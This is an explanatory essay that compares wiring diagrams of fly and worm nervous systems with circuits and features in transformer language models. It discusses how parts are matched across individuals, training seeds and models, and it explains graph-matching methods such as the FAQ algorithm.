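# Comparing Wiring Diagrams in Brains and Circuits in AI Models

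## Wiring diagrams in brains and circuits in AI models

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and of the synapses through which those neurons signal to each other. In *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, Barsotti, Correia and Cardona (2021) define comparative connectomics as mapping the wiring of a nervous system and then analysing its structure relative to another connectome, from a different species, genotype or stage of life. Researchers can also compare the left and right halves of one brain, or two animals of the same species.

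Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have a similar task, which is to explain what a trained neural network does from its internal parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that studying the connections between a network's neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in its weights. Much of the field has since searched for circuits, small parts of a model's computation that are enough to preserve some behaviour when the rest is removed. Researchers who find a circuit in one model soon want to know whether other models have it too. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) counts the universality of features and circuits among the field's main assumptions.

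In both fields, people are tempted to infer that two networks with similar wiring do the same computation. The strength of that inference depends partly on what a wiring diagram contains, and the two fields draw different kinds of diagrams.

### Making a connectome

Visible light cannot resolve the finest neuronal fibres, so most connectomics relies on electron microscopes. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) describe two ways to build a three-dimensional picture with these microscopes. One is to cut the tissue into sections about a thousandth as thick as a hair, collect them on tape and photograph them in order. The other is to scan the exposed face of a solid block, shave off the top layer and scan again, thousands of times.

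In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) used the block-face method to map the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. The sample is the size of a poppy seed. According to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, by the British research funder UKRI, the team first cut it into 66 pieces. Seven microscopes then ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres on a side.

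The next step is to trace each fibre from image to image, which people originally did by hand. Berg and colleagues used a flood-filling network for the first pass. This AI model starts from a point inside a cell and spreads outward until it meets a membrane. Other software detected synapses, identifying 46 million sites where a neuron releases its transmitter and 312 million receiving sites facing them. Its precision was 0.82 and its recall 0.81, so about one in five detections was false and it missed about one in five real synapses.

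Automatic tracing also breaks neurons into fragments and fuses neighbours together, and people have to correct these errors. This proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years, and many thin twigs still remained unattached to any neuron. Only 40.1% of connections have both ends on proofread neurons, or about 125 million of the 312 million. That is probably why UKRI says the same map has 124 million connections.

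The last step turns anatomy into a graph. Each neuron gets a number, and $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $i$ onto neuron $j$. These counts form a square matrix in which each row lists one neuron's outputs and each column lists one neuron's inputs. The graph is directed, because $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$ are separate counts, and weighted, because each entry records how many synapses there are, not just whether any exist. In the male fly, about 25.6 million of some 27.7 billion entries are above zero, so fewer than one in a thousand possible connections exists.

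Even this step involves choices. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) maps the brain of a fly larva and sorts its synapses into four matrices over the same neurons. The sorting depends on whether a synapse runs from an axon (a neuron's output branch) or a dendrite (its input branch), and onto which of the two. Axon-to-dendrite synapses, the textbook kind, made up 66.6% of the total, and axon-to-axon synapses made up another 25.8%. Adding the four matrices together, or keeping only the textbook kind, gives a different graph of the same brain.

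### The maps so far

| Connectome | What it covers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | nervous system of a roundworm | 302 |
| Fly larva | brain and its input neurons | 3,016 |
| Hemibrain | large part of an adult female fly's central brain | about 25,000 |
| Female nerve cord | adult fly's counterpart of the spinal cord | about 15,000 cell bodies |
| Male nerve cord | the same, with incoming fibres counted | about 23,000 |
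| FlyWire | whole brain of an adult female fly | 139,255 |
| Male nervous system | brain and nerve cord of one adult fly | 166,691 |

Researchers mapped the first wiring diagram, the roundworm's, in the 1980s. Quanta Magazine's *New Brain Maps Can Predict Behaviors* (2021) calls the effort heroic, since mapping just 302 neurons by hand took a decade. Jain and Lichtman report that researchers finished mapping eight more worms in 2021, after two years of work. A map of the fruit fly larva's brain, with about 548,000 synaptic sites, followed in 2023. FlyWire, which the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2025) dates to 2024, was the first map of a whole adult fly brain.

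The male map appeared as a preprint in October 2025, and the journal *Cell* published it in September 2026 as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The encyclopedia article *Drosophila connectome* lists a female adult map that also runs from brain to nerve cord. Complete maps of mammal brains remain far off, and the largest human samples cover about a cubic millimetre, a millionth of the brain.

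Berg and colleagues compared one male brain with two female brains. They sorted neurons into cell types by origin, shape or connections. They found 7,205 types that look alike in both sexes and 114 that occur in both but differ in form. Another 262 types exist only in the male and 69 only in the female. The differences cluster in the higher brain centres, while the sensory and motor periphery is largely the same.

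### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. With normalisation steps left out, one layer does this:

$$x' = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

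After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the other positions it can access (in most language models, the earlier ones) and brings in a mixture of their contents, weighted accordingly. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, consists of neurons and handles one position at a time. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds the result, called its activation, back into the stream along a fixed output direction. Many current models use a gated version that computes the activation from two weighted sums, $a(x) = \phi(w_g^\top x)\,(w_u^\top x)$, where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function.

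Single neurons in an AI model often respond to several unrelated things, because the model can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that stand for something recognisable. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as $x \approx \sum_k f_k d_k$, where the $d_k$ are thousands of candidate directions and all but a few of the strengths $f_k$ are zero on any given input. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that this decomposition is not unique. Electron microscopists have much less trouble dividing brain tissue into cells, because membranes mark the boundaries.

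Researchers learn what a component does by interfering with it. Ablation switches it off by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces its activation with the one from a different input. For example, a good model continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on both versions, then reruns one with a single head's activation copied from the other, and measures how far the answer shifts toward the other version's answer. If it shifts completely, that head's output is sufficient to change the behaviour. But He and colleagues caution that it may not be necessary, since the model may have other ways to produce the same behaviour.

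Removing a component may have a small effect because other components compensate, so small effects are harder to interpret than large ones. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that later components partly compensate when an attention head is removed, by an amount that varies from input to input. They compare this with a finding in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region of the bird's brain disrupts singing at once, while destroying the region permanently causes a deficit from which the bird recovers.

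### Three graphs under one name

AI researchers use the language of wiring for at least three different objects.

The full weight graph contains every component and every connection. If an MLP neuron adds to the residual stream along direction $o_i$ and a neuron in a later layer applies input weights $w_j$, the strength of their direct connection is the dot product $o_i \cdot w_j$, which can be positive or negative. Since all components share the residual stream, almost every earlier neuron has some connection to every later one. Indirect connections are harder to measure, because multiplying weights across several layers can give a misleading result. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in an image model. Some neurons in that model detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine-texture neurons two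 layers back excite them in one arrangement and inhibit them in the other, so the two effects cancel in the product and the neurons appear unconnected.

An extracted circuit is much smaller. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) defines a circuit in the usual way, as a subgraph that connects the input to the unembedding and suffices to produce a target behaviour. Its nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and its edges are causal dependencies. Extracting one requires a task, a set of prompts, a scoring method and a cutoff. Kong and colleagues scored every edge by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 1,000. They call the result a summary of the strongest edges, not a complete circuit.

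They then compared ordinary language models with versions that other teams had retrained to fill in masked words in any order. They measured Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in at least one. On the Mary-and-John task, one pair of models scored 0.193, or about 320 shared edges out of 1,000. On a task where the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a given target, the same pair scored 0.008, or about 16 shared edges.

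An attribution graph is even narrower because it covers only one input. Its nodes are the features active on that input, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. An edge's weight is roughly the earlier feature's activity times the strength of its connection to the later one. A feature that is inactive on that input does not appear in the graph, even if its connections are strong.

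Of the three, the full weight graph most resembles a connectome. Both aim to include every connection, and researchers can draw either without first choosing a behaviour. The extracted circuit is more like the drawings of the nineteenth-century anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, which, according to Jain and Lichtman, showed only the connections consistent with the pathway he wanted to illustrate. Finding the same circuit in two models is therefore most like finding two such drawings that agree, and some of the agreement may come from how the researcher selected the connections. The attribution graph is closer to a recording of one moment's activity laid over the wiring.

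A connectome resembles a model's weight graph but is far sparser, since nearly all entries in a fly's matrix are zero and nearly all in a transformer's are non-zero. Voss and colleagues wrote that a connectome shows neuroscientists only which weights are non-zero. That now slightly understates what is known, because synapse counts give a rough measure of strength, and Berg and colleagues predicted each neuron's transmitter, which suggests whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. These are still estimates, whereas a model's weights are known exactly.

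Some published graphs show correlated activity rather than wiring. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin linked features in two small Gemma models that tended to be active together across a million tokens, so the edges are not weights. They report densely connected modules, highly connected hubs and other properties at values close to those of the cerebral cortex. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop paper, borrows neuroscientists' terms to distinguish three kinds of graph: structural connectivity for weights, functional connectivity for correlated activity and effective connectivity for the effects that patching measures. It also asks that every claim about a model's graph come with a "contract" stating what the nodes and edges are, which prompts were used, what the random baseline is and which behaviour the graph should predict. It argues that without a contract,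 such claims mainly reflect preprocessing choices.

### What each field can do that the other cannot

Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists large advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains. A researcher can read every weight, record every neuron on millions of inputs without noise, and find the same neurons unchanged the next day. Networks are also easy to edit, and one team rebuilt part of an image model by hand and spliced it back in. Many researchers can study the same network. Olah and colleagues at other institutions all know unit 447 in layer 4c of one image model as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron will soon lose access to it and can never share it with other researchers.

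Retraining matters even more for comparisons. A researcher can produce many more individuals of the same kind by changing only the seed, the random starting point of a training run. This takes little compute for a small model. Nobody can rerun a fly's development, and mapping the wiring of each additional adult takes many person-years.

Unlike artificial networks, brains offer independent evidence for identifying their parts. A fly neuron has a cell body in a particular place, a shape, a transmitter, and a lineage traceable to a known stem cell. Using shape together with connections, Berg and colleagues found a matching cell type in earlier maps for 97.5% of the male's neurons. In the larva, Winding and colleagues paired 93% of brain neurons with a partner in the opposite hemisphere. An MLP neuron has only an index. Shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the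 model's computation unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect neuron 447 in one training run to correspond to neuron 447 in another.

Methods have moved between the fields for some time. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists developed in 2008 for recordings of human brain activity and later applied to artificial networks. Recent proposals are more ambitious. He and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Hu and colleagues draw principles of inference from the history of neuroscience, including a test of what stays constant across seeds when individual components change. *A Path Already Walked* offers eight specific tests,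 each with a condition under which it would fail. These are research programmes more than results, and by its own account the workshop paper reports no transformer experiments.

### From similar wiring to similar computation

Suppose a researcher finds that two networks have similar wiring and concludes that they compute alike. The conclusion follows only if all of these hold:

1. The parts correspond. There are grounds, such as common descent or a shared role, for counting a node in one network as the same part as a node in the other.
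2. The pairing can be found. A real correspondence is of no use if no procedure recovers it.
3. The likeness holds up against noise and individual variation. Maps contain errors, and two flies or two seeds differ anyway.
4. It does not hang on how the researcher drew the graph, including the choice of nodes, edges and cutoff.
5. It exceeds chance. Two random networks with enough connections will share some of them.
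6. It is not merely inherited. Related species, or a model and its retrained copy, may have the same wiring only because nothing has changed it since they parted.
7. Wiring settles function. Once the connections are fixed, nothing else that matters to the computation is free to vary.

The comparison by Kong and colleagues shows how these can conflict. They didn't have to work out which heads to pair, because each head in the retrained model started out as the same head in the original. But this shared origin also makes inheritance the obvious explanation for whatever overlap remains.

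People also infer different computation from different wiring. This is equivalent to the converse of the first inference, that networks that compute alike must have the same wiring. It needs the premise that only one wiring can perform a given computation. Kong and colleagues rely on this premise when they read a low overlap as a sign that the retrained model has recruited different computational routes. Sharing only sixteen edges in a thousand is a big change in the graph, but it implies a change in the computation only if the old computation could not have run on the new edges.

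## What makes two parts the same part

Comparing two wiring diagrams begins with pairing their parts. Two flies share a connection from neuron A to neuron B only if each fly has both neurons, so researchers must decide which cells in one fly correspond to which in the other. Biologists distinguish several ways parts can be alike, and these support different conclusions.

### Homology, analogy and resemblance

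Two parts are homologous if they descend from the same part in a common ancestor. For example, goldfish and zebrafish both inherited a pair of giant hindbrain neurons, the Mauthner cells, from an ancestral fish. These neurons trigger a fast escape turn. Strictly speaking, each fish inherits the developmental programme that builds the neurons rather than the neurons themselves. That programme runs on both sides of the brain, which is why biologists also call a neuron on the left and its partner on the right homologous.

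Analogous parts do the same job but did not inherit it from a common source. In the fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, about two thousand neurons called Kenyon cells turn overlapping odour signals into sparse patterns that are easy to tell apart. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, call this analogous to what happens in the mammalian cerebellum. The two structures probably evolved separately.

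Two parts merely resemble each other when they are alike on some measure but share neither an origin nor a role. Schlegel and colleagues point out that two fly neurons can have similar connections but come from different stem cells or release different transmitters. One may excite its targets while the other inhibits them, and a table of synapse counts would not show the difference.

### Four kinds of evidence about a neuron

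An electron microscope shows a brain at one moment, so researchers have to infer common descent from lineage, position, shape and connections.

Lineage is the criterion closest to homology. About 120 stem cells on each side produce most of the fly's central brain. Each divides in a fixed order, and its offspring usually form two groups, called hemilineages, whose fibres enter the brain in a single bundle. By following these bundles, Schlegel and colleagues assigned 88% of the central brain neurons in the FlyWire map to 183 hemilineages. The number of neurons in a hemilineage differed by only about 3% between left and right. But most hemilineages have 60 to 282 neurons, counting both sides, so lineage narrows the candidates for a match but doesn't identify a single neuron.

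In the roundworm *C. elegans*, the location of the cell body is usually enough to name a neuron, because neurons arise through the same sequence of divisions in every worm and end up in nearly the same places. Close neighbours in the head sometimes swap positions, though. In the fly, cell bodies are packed into a layer around the outside of the brain, with many siblings side by side, so a cell's exact position does not identify it. The route of its fibre is a better guide, though even that can vary. In the FlyWire brain, one large bundle of visual axons takes its normal path on the right but loops around the wrong side of a landmark on the left, and the axons still reach their correct targets.

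To compare shapes, Schlegel and colleagues warped the hemibrain, an earlier map of part of another female's brain, into FlyWire's coordinates, then used a program called NBLAST to score how closely the branches of two neurons run together. They estimated that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a very similar-looking neuron in FlyWire. Shape can still be misleading. Some neurons repeat in columns, so two neurons of the same type may not overlap at all. Neurons that look the same can also differ in their connections. The hemibrain team had grouped six similar-looking neurons as one type, AOTU063, but their connections divide them into two groups, and the same two groups appear in all three hemispheres that the two maps cover.

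Connections are the most precise evidence, but a researcher can't tell whether two neurons in different brains have the same partners until some of those partners have been matched. Schlegel and colleagues therefore matched the obvious cases by shape first, then compared the remaining neurons by their connections to those already matched. The hemibrain team, which had only one hemisphere to work with, had used connections to divide some of its shape-based types into 640 connection-based types. Only 14% of these were found again in FlyWire.

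### Testing one brain's cell types against another

The hemibrain team had sorted neurons by shape into 5,235 cell types. Schlegel and colleagues treated each type as a prediction that, if the type is real, both hemispheres of the FlyWire brain should contain a distinct group of cells with the same properties.

| Result for the hemibrain type | Types | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found again unambiguously | 2,920 | 56% |
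| Found after merging or splitting | 664 | 13% |
| Not re-identified | 1,651 | 32% |

Almost every neuron had a lookalike, yet a third of the types had no counterpart. This is partly because the hemibrain sample cuts off some neurons at its edges, which made them harder to match, but Schlegel and colleagues found that this was not the main cause. They repeatedly found what they call "chains" of ambiguity among types that were very similar to begin with. Suppose P, Q and R are three such types. One FlyWire neuron matches P and Q about equally well, its neighbour matches Q and R, and the next matches R and something else. Any decision about one neuron affects the others, and the chain has no firm match to start from.

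One would expect chains like this if some of the original types were overfitted to a single animal. Any two neurons in one brain differ. The difference may separate two types or be an accident of that individual's development, and even an expert often can't tell which from one hemisphere. The hemibrain team split types when in doubt because other researchers could merge them later. Merging wasn't enough, because accidental differences don't always just divide real types into smaller ones.

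Schlegel and colleagues also re-sorted 897 neurons of the fan-shaped body, part of the fly's navigation centre, using all three hemispheres and setting aside the old labels. They got 114 types, compared with 146 in the hemibrain. Of the new types, 44% corresponded one-to-one with an old type, and another 23% were simple splits or merges. The remaining 33% recombined neurons from several old types, so merging alone could not have repaired the original boundaries.

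Under one proposed definition, a set of neurons counts as a cell type only if it has counterparts in a second brain and each member resembles those counterparts more closely than it resembles any other cell in its own brain. In practice, researchers look for the smallest clusters that contain neurons from every hemisphere in roughly equal numbers. The definition refers only to similarity, but it should identify homologous cells, because a similarity shared between flies is more likely to come from an inherited programme than from the same accident happening twice.

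Comparing the two hemispheres of one brain is a weak test of cell types, because the hemispheres share some peculiarities. When Schlegel and colleagues defined types from FlyWire's two hemispheres and then added the hemibrain, which comes from another fly, 70% of the types needed at most minor edits. They recommend using at least three hemispheres to define types. Berg and colleagues later matched nearly all of a male fly's neurons to types from earlier maps, which suggests that types defined this way apply to other animals.

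Individual cells don't always have counterparts in another fly, even when their type does. The hemibrain has 1,917 Kenyon cells and each side of the FlyWire brain has nearly 2,600, so those cells can't be paired one to one. About a third of types differ in cell count between the two brains, usually by very little, so comparisons between flies often treat a whole type as a single node.

### Descent in AI models

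Two language models trained from different seeds may have the same architecture and training data, but no part of one descends from any part of the other. If both develop an attention head that does the same thing, the heads are analogous, because the models converged on them under the same training pressure.

A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model's weights, so each of its heads descends from the head with the same index in the base. This is homology in the strict sense, and it holds even if further training changes what the head does. Corresponding parts of two models fine-tuned from the same base are also homologous, because they descend from the same part of that base. The retrained models that Kong and colleagues studied are homologous to their originals in this way.

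Researchers need other grounds for calling parts of separately trained models the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five "axes of correspondence", partly modelled on how neuroscientists identify cells. Trott tested two of them on a simple component, the 1-back head, which attends from each token to the previous one. The test used Pythia, a family of open language models. Its makers released checkpoints from throughout training and nine extra runs with different seeds. The smallest version, Pythia-14M, has 14 million parameters and only 24 attention heads.

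| Axis | Two heads correspond if they | 1-back heads in nine Pythia-14M seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | not tested |
| Positional | sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | layer 3 or layer 4 |
| Developmental | appear at the same point in training | near step 1,000 |
| Relational | interact with other components in the same way | not tested |
| Configurational | occupy the same region of weight or activation space | not tested |

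To find these heads, Trott computed a score for each head $h$ on sentences of $n$ tokens:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

Here $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of attention that the head gives from token $i$ to the token before it. A head that attends only to the previous token scores 1. In every seed, the highest score rose sharply around training step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. Across Pythia models of four sizes, the training curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. The heads' positions were much less consistent, even between seeds of the same size. Models from different families can differ far more. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) found that two code models handled the same programming concepts 12 to 13 layers apart.

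The timing result is striking but does little to identify a particular head. Trott cites several studies in which specialised circuits begin to form after roughly two to ten billion tokens, so many different heads appear in the same window. Timing is therefore more useful for ruling out a match between two heads than for confirming one.

### Following one head across nine seeds

A second study followed a head whose role is better understood. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models handle ambiguous words such as "lamb", whose meaning differs after "marinated" and after "friendly". In the main release of Pythia-14M, head 2 of layer 3 attended strongly from the ambiguous word to the clue before it. They scored the model on how well the distances between its representations of a word in different sentences predicted people's judgments of how related the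 meanings were. Disabling the layer's candidate heads, heads 1 and 2, lowered the score more than disabling control heads in the same layer did, by a difference of about 21% of the intact model's score.

These heads contribute to disambiguation, but further tests showed they do different things. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 attended mainly to "of", the word just before "lamb". Head 2 was behaving like a 1-back head that happens to help when the clue comes immediately before the noun.

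Across the nine other seeds, the head that attended most to the clue was in layer 3 in about half and in layer 4 in the rest. The timing was again similar, with the largest changes between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But Rivière and Trott ran the rewording and disabling tests only on the main release. If another seed has a strong head in layer 4, it could be the counterpart of head 1 or head 2, since both attend to the clue in the original sentences. This is much like the fly's chains of ambiguity, where a part in one individual has two plausible counterparts in another and the measurements available for both don't distinguish between them.

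Repeating those tests on every seed would help to settle the functional axis, which Trott considers the only one strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function. That standard is sensible for cataloguing mechanisms, but it makes it hard to argue from similar wiring to similar computation. A researcher who pairs heads because they do the same job has already assumed that their computation is similar, and can at most ask whether their wiring is similar too. A fly neuroscientist can pair two neurons by lineage and shape without knowing what either does, and then study their function. Separately trained models offer few ways to pair heads without relying on function. Layer and timing are independent of function, but in the Pythia seeds the layer varied and the timing was too widely shared to single out one head.

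### Neurons or features

Perhaps correspondence looks weak because researchers are comparing the wrong units. The best-known attempt to match individual neurons across seeds is by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five separately trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and recorded every MLP neuron on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in one copy they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, and computed its excess correlation:

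$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar{\rho}^{m}_{ij}\right)$$

The sum runs over the other copies $M$. The first term is the correlation with the best partner in copy $m$, and the second is the best correlation after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of that copy. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves only the agreement that depends on individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, but noted that no principled threshold exists.

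Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.16% in the smaller GPT-2. The neurons that passed were unusually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, some to medical text, and some fired if the previous token contained a comma. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that more than 80% of universal neurons stayed universal at later training checkpoints, and that ablating them significantly worsened the model's predictions.

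Two models may represent the same things even if only a small share of their neurons are universal, because they could use the same set of directions for their concepts but spread them over their neurons differently. This is one reason to compare features found by sparse autoencoders. But an autoencoder is also a trained network, and the features it finds can depend on its random seed. Training two autoencoders with different seeds on the same model tests whether they find the same features. Any disagreement comes from the autoencoders, since the model is the same.

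In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ran this check on a Google model that turns text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. At each of three widths (the number of candidate features), they trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in seed. They counted two features as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, and allowed each feature at most one match.

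| Width | Features active per text | Matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

Unrelated features would rarely reach a cosine of 0.7 by chance, even though that threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.06 of zero. As the autoencoder gets wider, the share of features that match falls, but the number that match keeps growing.

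Peng and colleagues have a theory that predicts this pattern. It assumes that a fixed set of "atomic" features exists, that only a few are active on any input, and that the inputs combine them in enough different ways. Under these assumptions, they proved that no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity can describe every input exactly, and that a smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They also proved that autoencoders too small to hold all the atoms recover the most common ones. The features that vary between seeds should therefore be the rare ones, and wider autoencoders should recover more of them. These results answer the objection that the decomposition into features is arbitrary only if the atoms exist, which the theorems do not prove.

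Other experiments show that feature stability depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could be, and almost none when 256 could be. This does not refute the theory of atomic features, which also requires roughly the right number of active features. But a researcher who chose 256 would have concluded that the model has hardly any reproducible features.

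The number of features that match also depends on the test. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter one, requiring two features to agree in both the direction that activates them and the direction they write back. Peng and colleagues compared only the write-back direction across seeds. They found that 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-wide autoencoder recurred in every larger one when matched by direction, but only 59.7% did when they required the features to be active on the same texts.

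Features that fail to recur may still reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across several models and types of autoencoder, stable features account for most of the reconstruction of the model's activations and the preservation of its predictions. Unstable features contribute little individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms of text. As a group, however, they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. If the model stores something in a plane, for instance, many pairs of directions span that plane equally well, and training runs with different seeds may find different pairs. Similarly, in the fan-shaped body, the same population of neurons was present in every hemisphere, but the boundaries drawn within it proved unreliable. In such cases the subspace is a better candidate for the shared part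 than any single feature within it, and a wider autoencoder would not necessarily settle on one set of directions.

The 87% for features and the 1.3% for neurons are not directly comparable, because the first figure compares two decompositions of one model and the second compares different models. A fairer comparison comes from the autoencoders that Peng and colleagues trained on two unrelated text models, one from Google and one based on Llama. Of the 131,072 features in each, about 11,000 (8%) had a partner in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. Both shares are higher than the share of GPT-2 neurons that matched between seeds of a single architecture, although Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline from their scores and Peng and colleagues did not. Features are probably the better unit for matching parts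 across models. The shared features include ones for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Because the pairing relies on which texts activate the features, it provides no evidence about whether the two models compute them through similar connections.

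## Finding corresponding parts from their connections

Researchers can also pair the parts of two networks using only their connections. If both networks follow the same wiring plan, some pairing of their nodes should make the connections match, and most other pairings should not. Graph matching is the search for that pairing.

### Counting disagreements

Let $A$ and $B$ be the connection matrices of two networks with $n$ nodes each. A permutation matrix $P$ records a pairing: $P_{ij}$ is 1 if the pairing joins node $i$ of the first network to node $j$ of the second, and 0 otherwise. The product $PBP^\top$ is the second network with its nodes rearranged into the order of their partners. Graph matching means choosing $P$ to minimise

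$$\lVert A - PBP^\top \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,k}\left(A_{ik} - B_{\pi(i)\pi(k)}\right)^2,$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the partner of node $i$. If every entry is 0 or 1, this sum counts disagreements, which are connections that exist in one network but are missing between the corresponding nodes of the other. With synapse counts, matching a connection of 10 synapses to one of 7 adds 9 to the sum.

Suppose the first network has neurons 1 to 4 and the connections 1→2, 2→3, 2→4 and 3→1. The second has neurons a to d and the connections a→b, a→d, c→a and d→c. The table shows the second network's connections relabeled with the first network's numbers under two pairings of the neurons.

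| Second network | Pairing 1–a, 2–b, 3–c, 4–d | Pairing 1–c, 2–a, 3–d, 4–b |
|---|---|---|
| a→b | 1→2, shared | 2→4, shared |
| a→d | 1→4, absent from the first | 2→3, shared |
| c→a | 3→1, shared | 1→2, shared |
| d→c | 4→3, absent from the first | 3→1, shared |
| Left over in the first network | 2→3 and 2→4 | none |
| Disagreements | 4 | 0 |

The second pairing has no disagreements, but only the connection 3→1 distinguishes neuron 3 from neuron 4, since both receive input from neuron 2. Suppose that whoever traced the second network missed d→c and recorded a false connection b→c. The correct pairing would then have two disagreements, while the wrong pairing that swaps b and d would have none and would fit best.

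### Why the problem is hard

Four neurons allow 24 pairings, and a hundred allow about $10^{158}$. The number of pairings is only part of the difficulty. Assigning $n$ workers to $n$ jobs also involves $n!$ possibilities, but if each worker has a fixed score for each job, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment in a time that grows only with the cube of $n$. Graph matching is harder because the pairs have no fixed scores. Whether 3 is a good match for d depends on which partners 1 and 2 have.

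Graph matching is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The case where the second network is a single loop through all $n$ nodes shows why. If the first network contains a round trip that visits every node exactly once, the best pairing matches the loop to that trip, and the only disagreements are the first network's remaining connections. Without such a trip, every pairing has more disagreements than that. A fast method for graph matching would therefore reveal whether any network contains such a round trip, which is a classic NP-complete problem. No known method solves every case in polynomial time, so in practice researchers look for a good pairing without a guarantee that it is the best.

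### The FAQ algorithm

Vogelstein, Conroy and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Approximate Quadratic Programming for Graph Matching*, introduced a widely used method known as FAQ. Only one term of the squared norm depends on the pairing, so minimising the norm is the same as minimising

$$f(P) = -\operatorname{tr}(APB^\top P^\top),$$

which is minus the overlap between the two sets of connections. The algorithm then works as follows.

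1. Relax the problem by letting $P$ contain fractions, provided that every row and column still sums to 1. An entry of 0.3 is a partial match. Start with every entry equal to $1/n$, which favours no pairing.
2. Compute the gradient, $\nabla f(P) = -(APB^\top + A^\top PB)$. Entry $(i,j)$ measures how well the outputs and inputs of node $i$ agree with those of node $j$, given the current partial matches among their partners.
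3. Find the permutation $Q$ that minimises $\operatorname{tr}(Q^\top \nabla f(P))$. With the gradient held fixed, every possible pair has a fixed cost, so the Hungarian algorithm can do this.
4. Step towards $Q$ by replacing $P$ with $\alpha P + (1-\alpha)Q$, using the $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that makes $f$ lowest. Along this line $f$ is a quadratic in $\alpha$, so the best value is easy to calculate.
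5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $P$ hardly changes.
6. Project the result back onto the permutations by solving one last assignment problem, which turns the fractions into a definite pairing.

In the four-node example (before the tracing error), the first gradient depends only on how many inputs and outputs each neuron has. Neurons 2 and a each have two outputs, and neurons 4 and b have none, so the first assignment pairs 2 with a and 4 with b. The counts don't determine which of c and d belongs with 1 and which with 3. If the algorithm chooses correctly, the best step goes all the way to the right pairing. If it chooses wrongly, the best step goes only halfway, and the second gradient, which reflects which neurons connect to which, leads to the right pairing.

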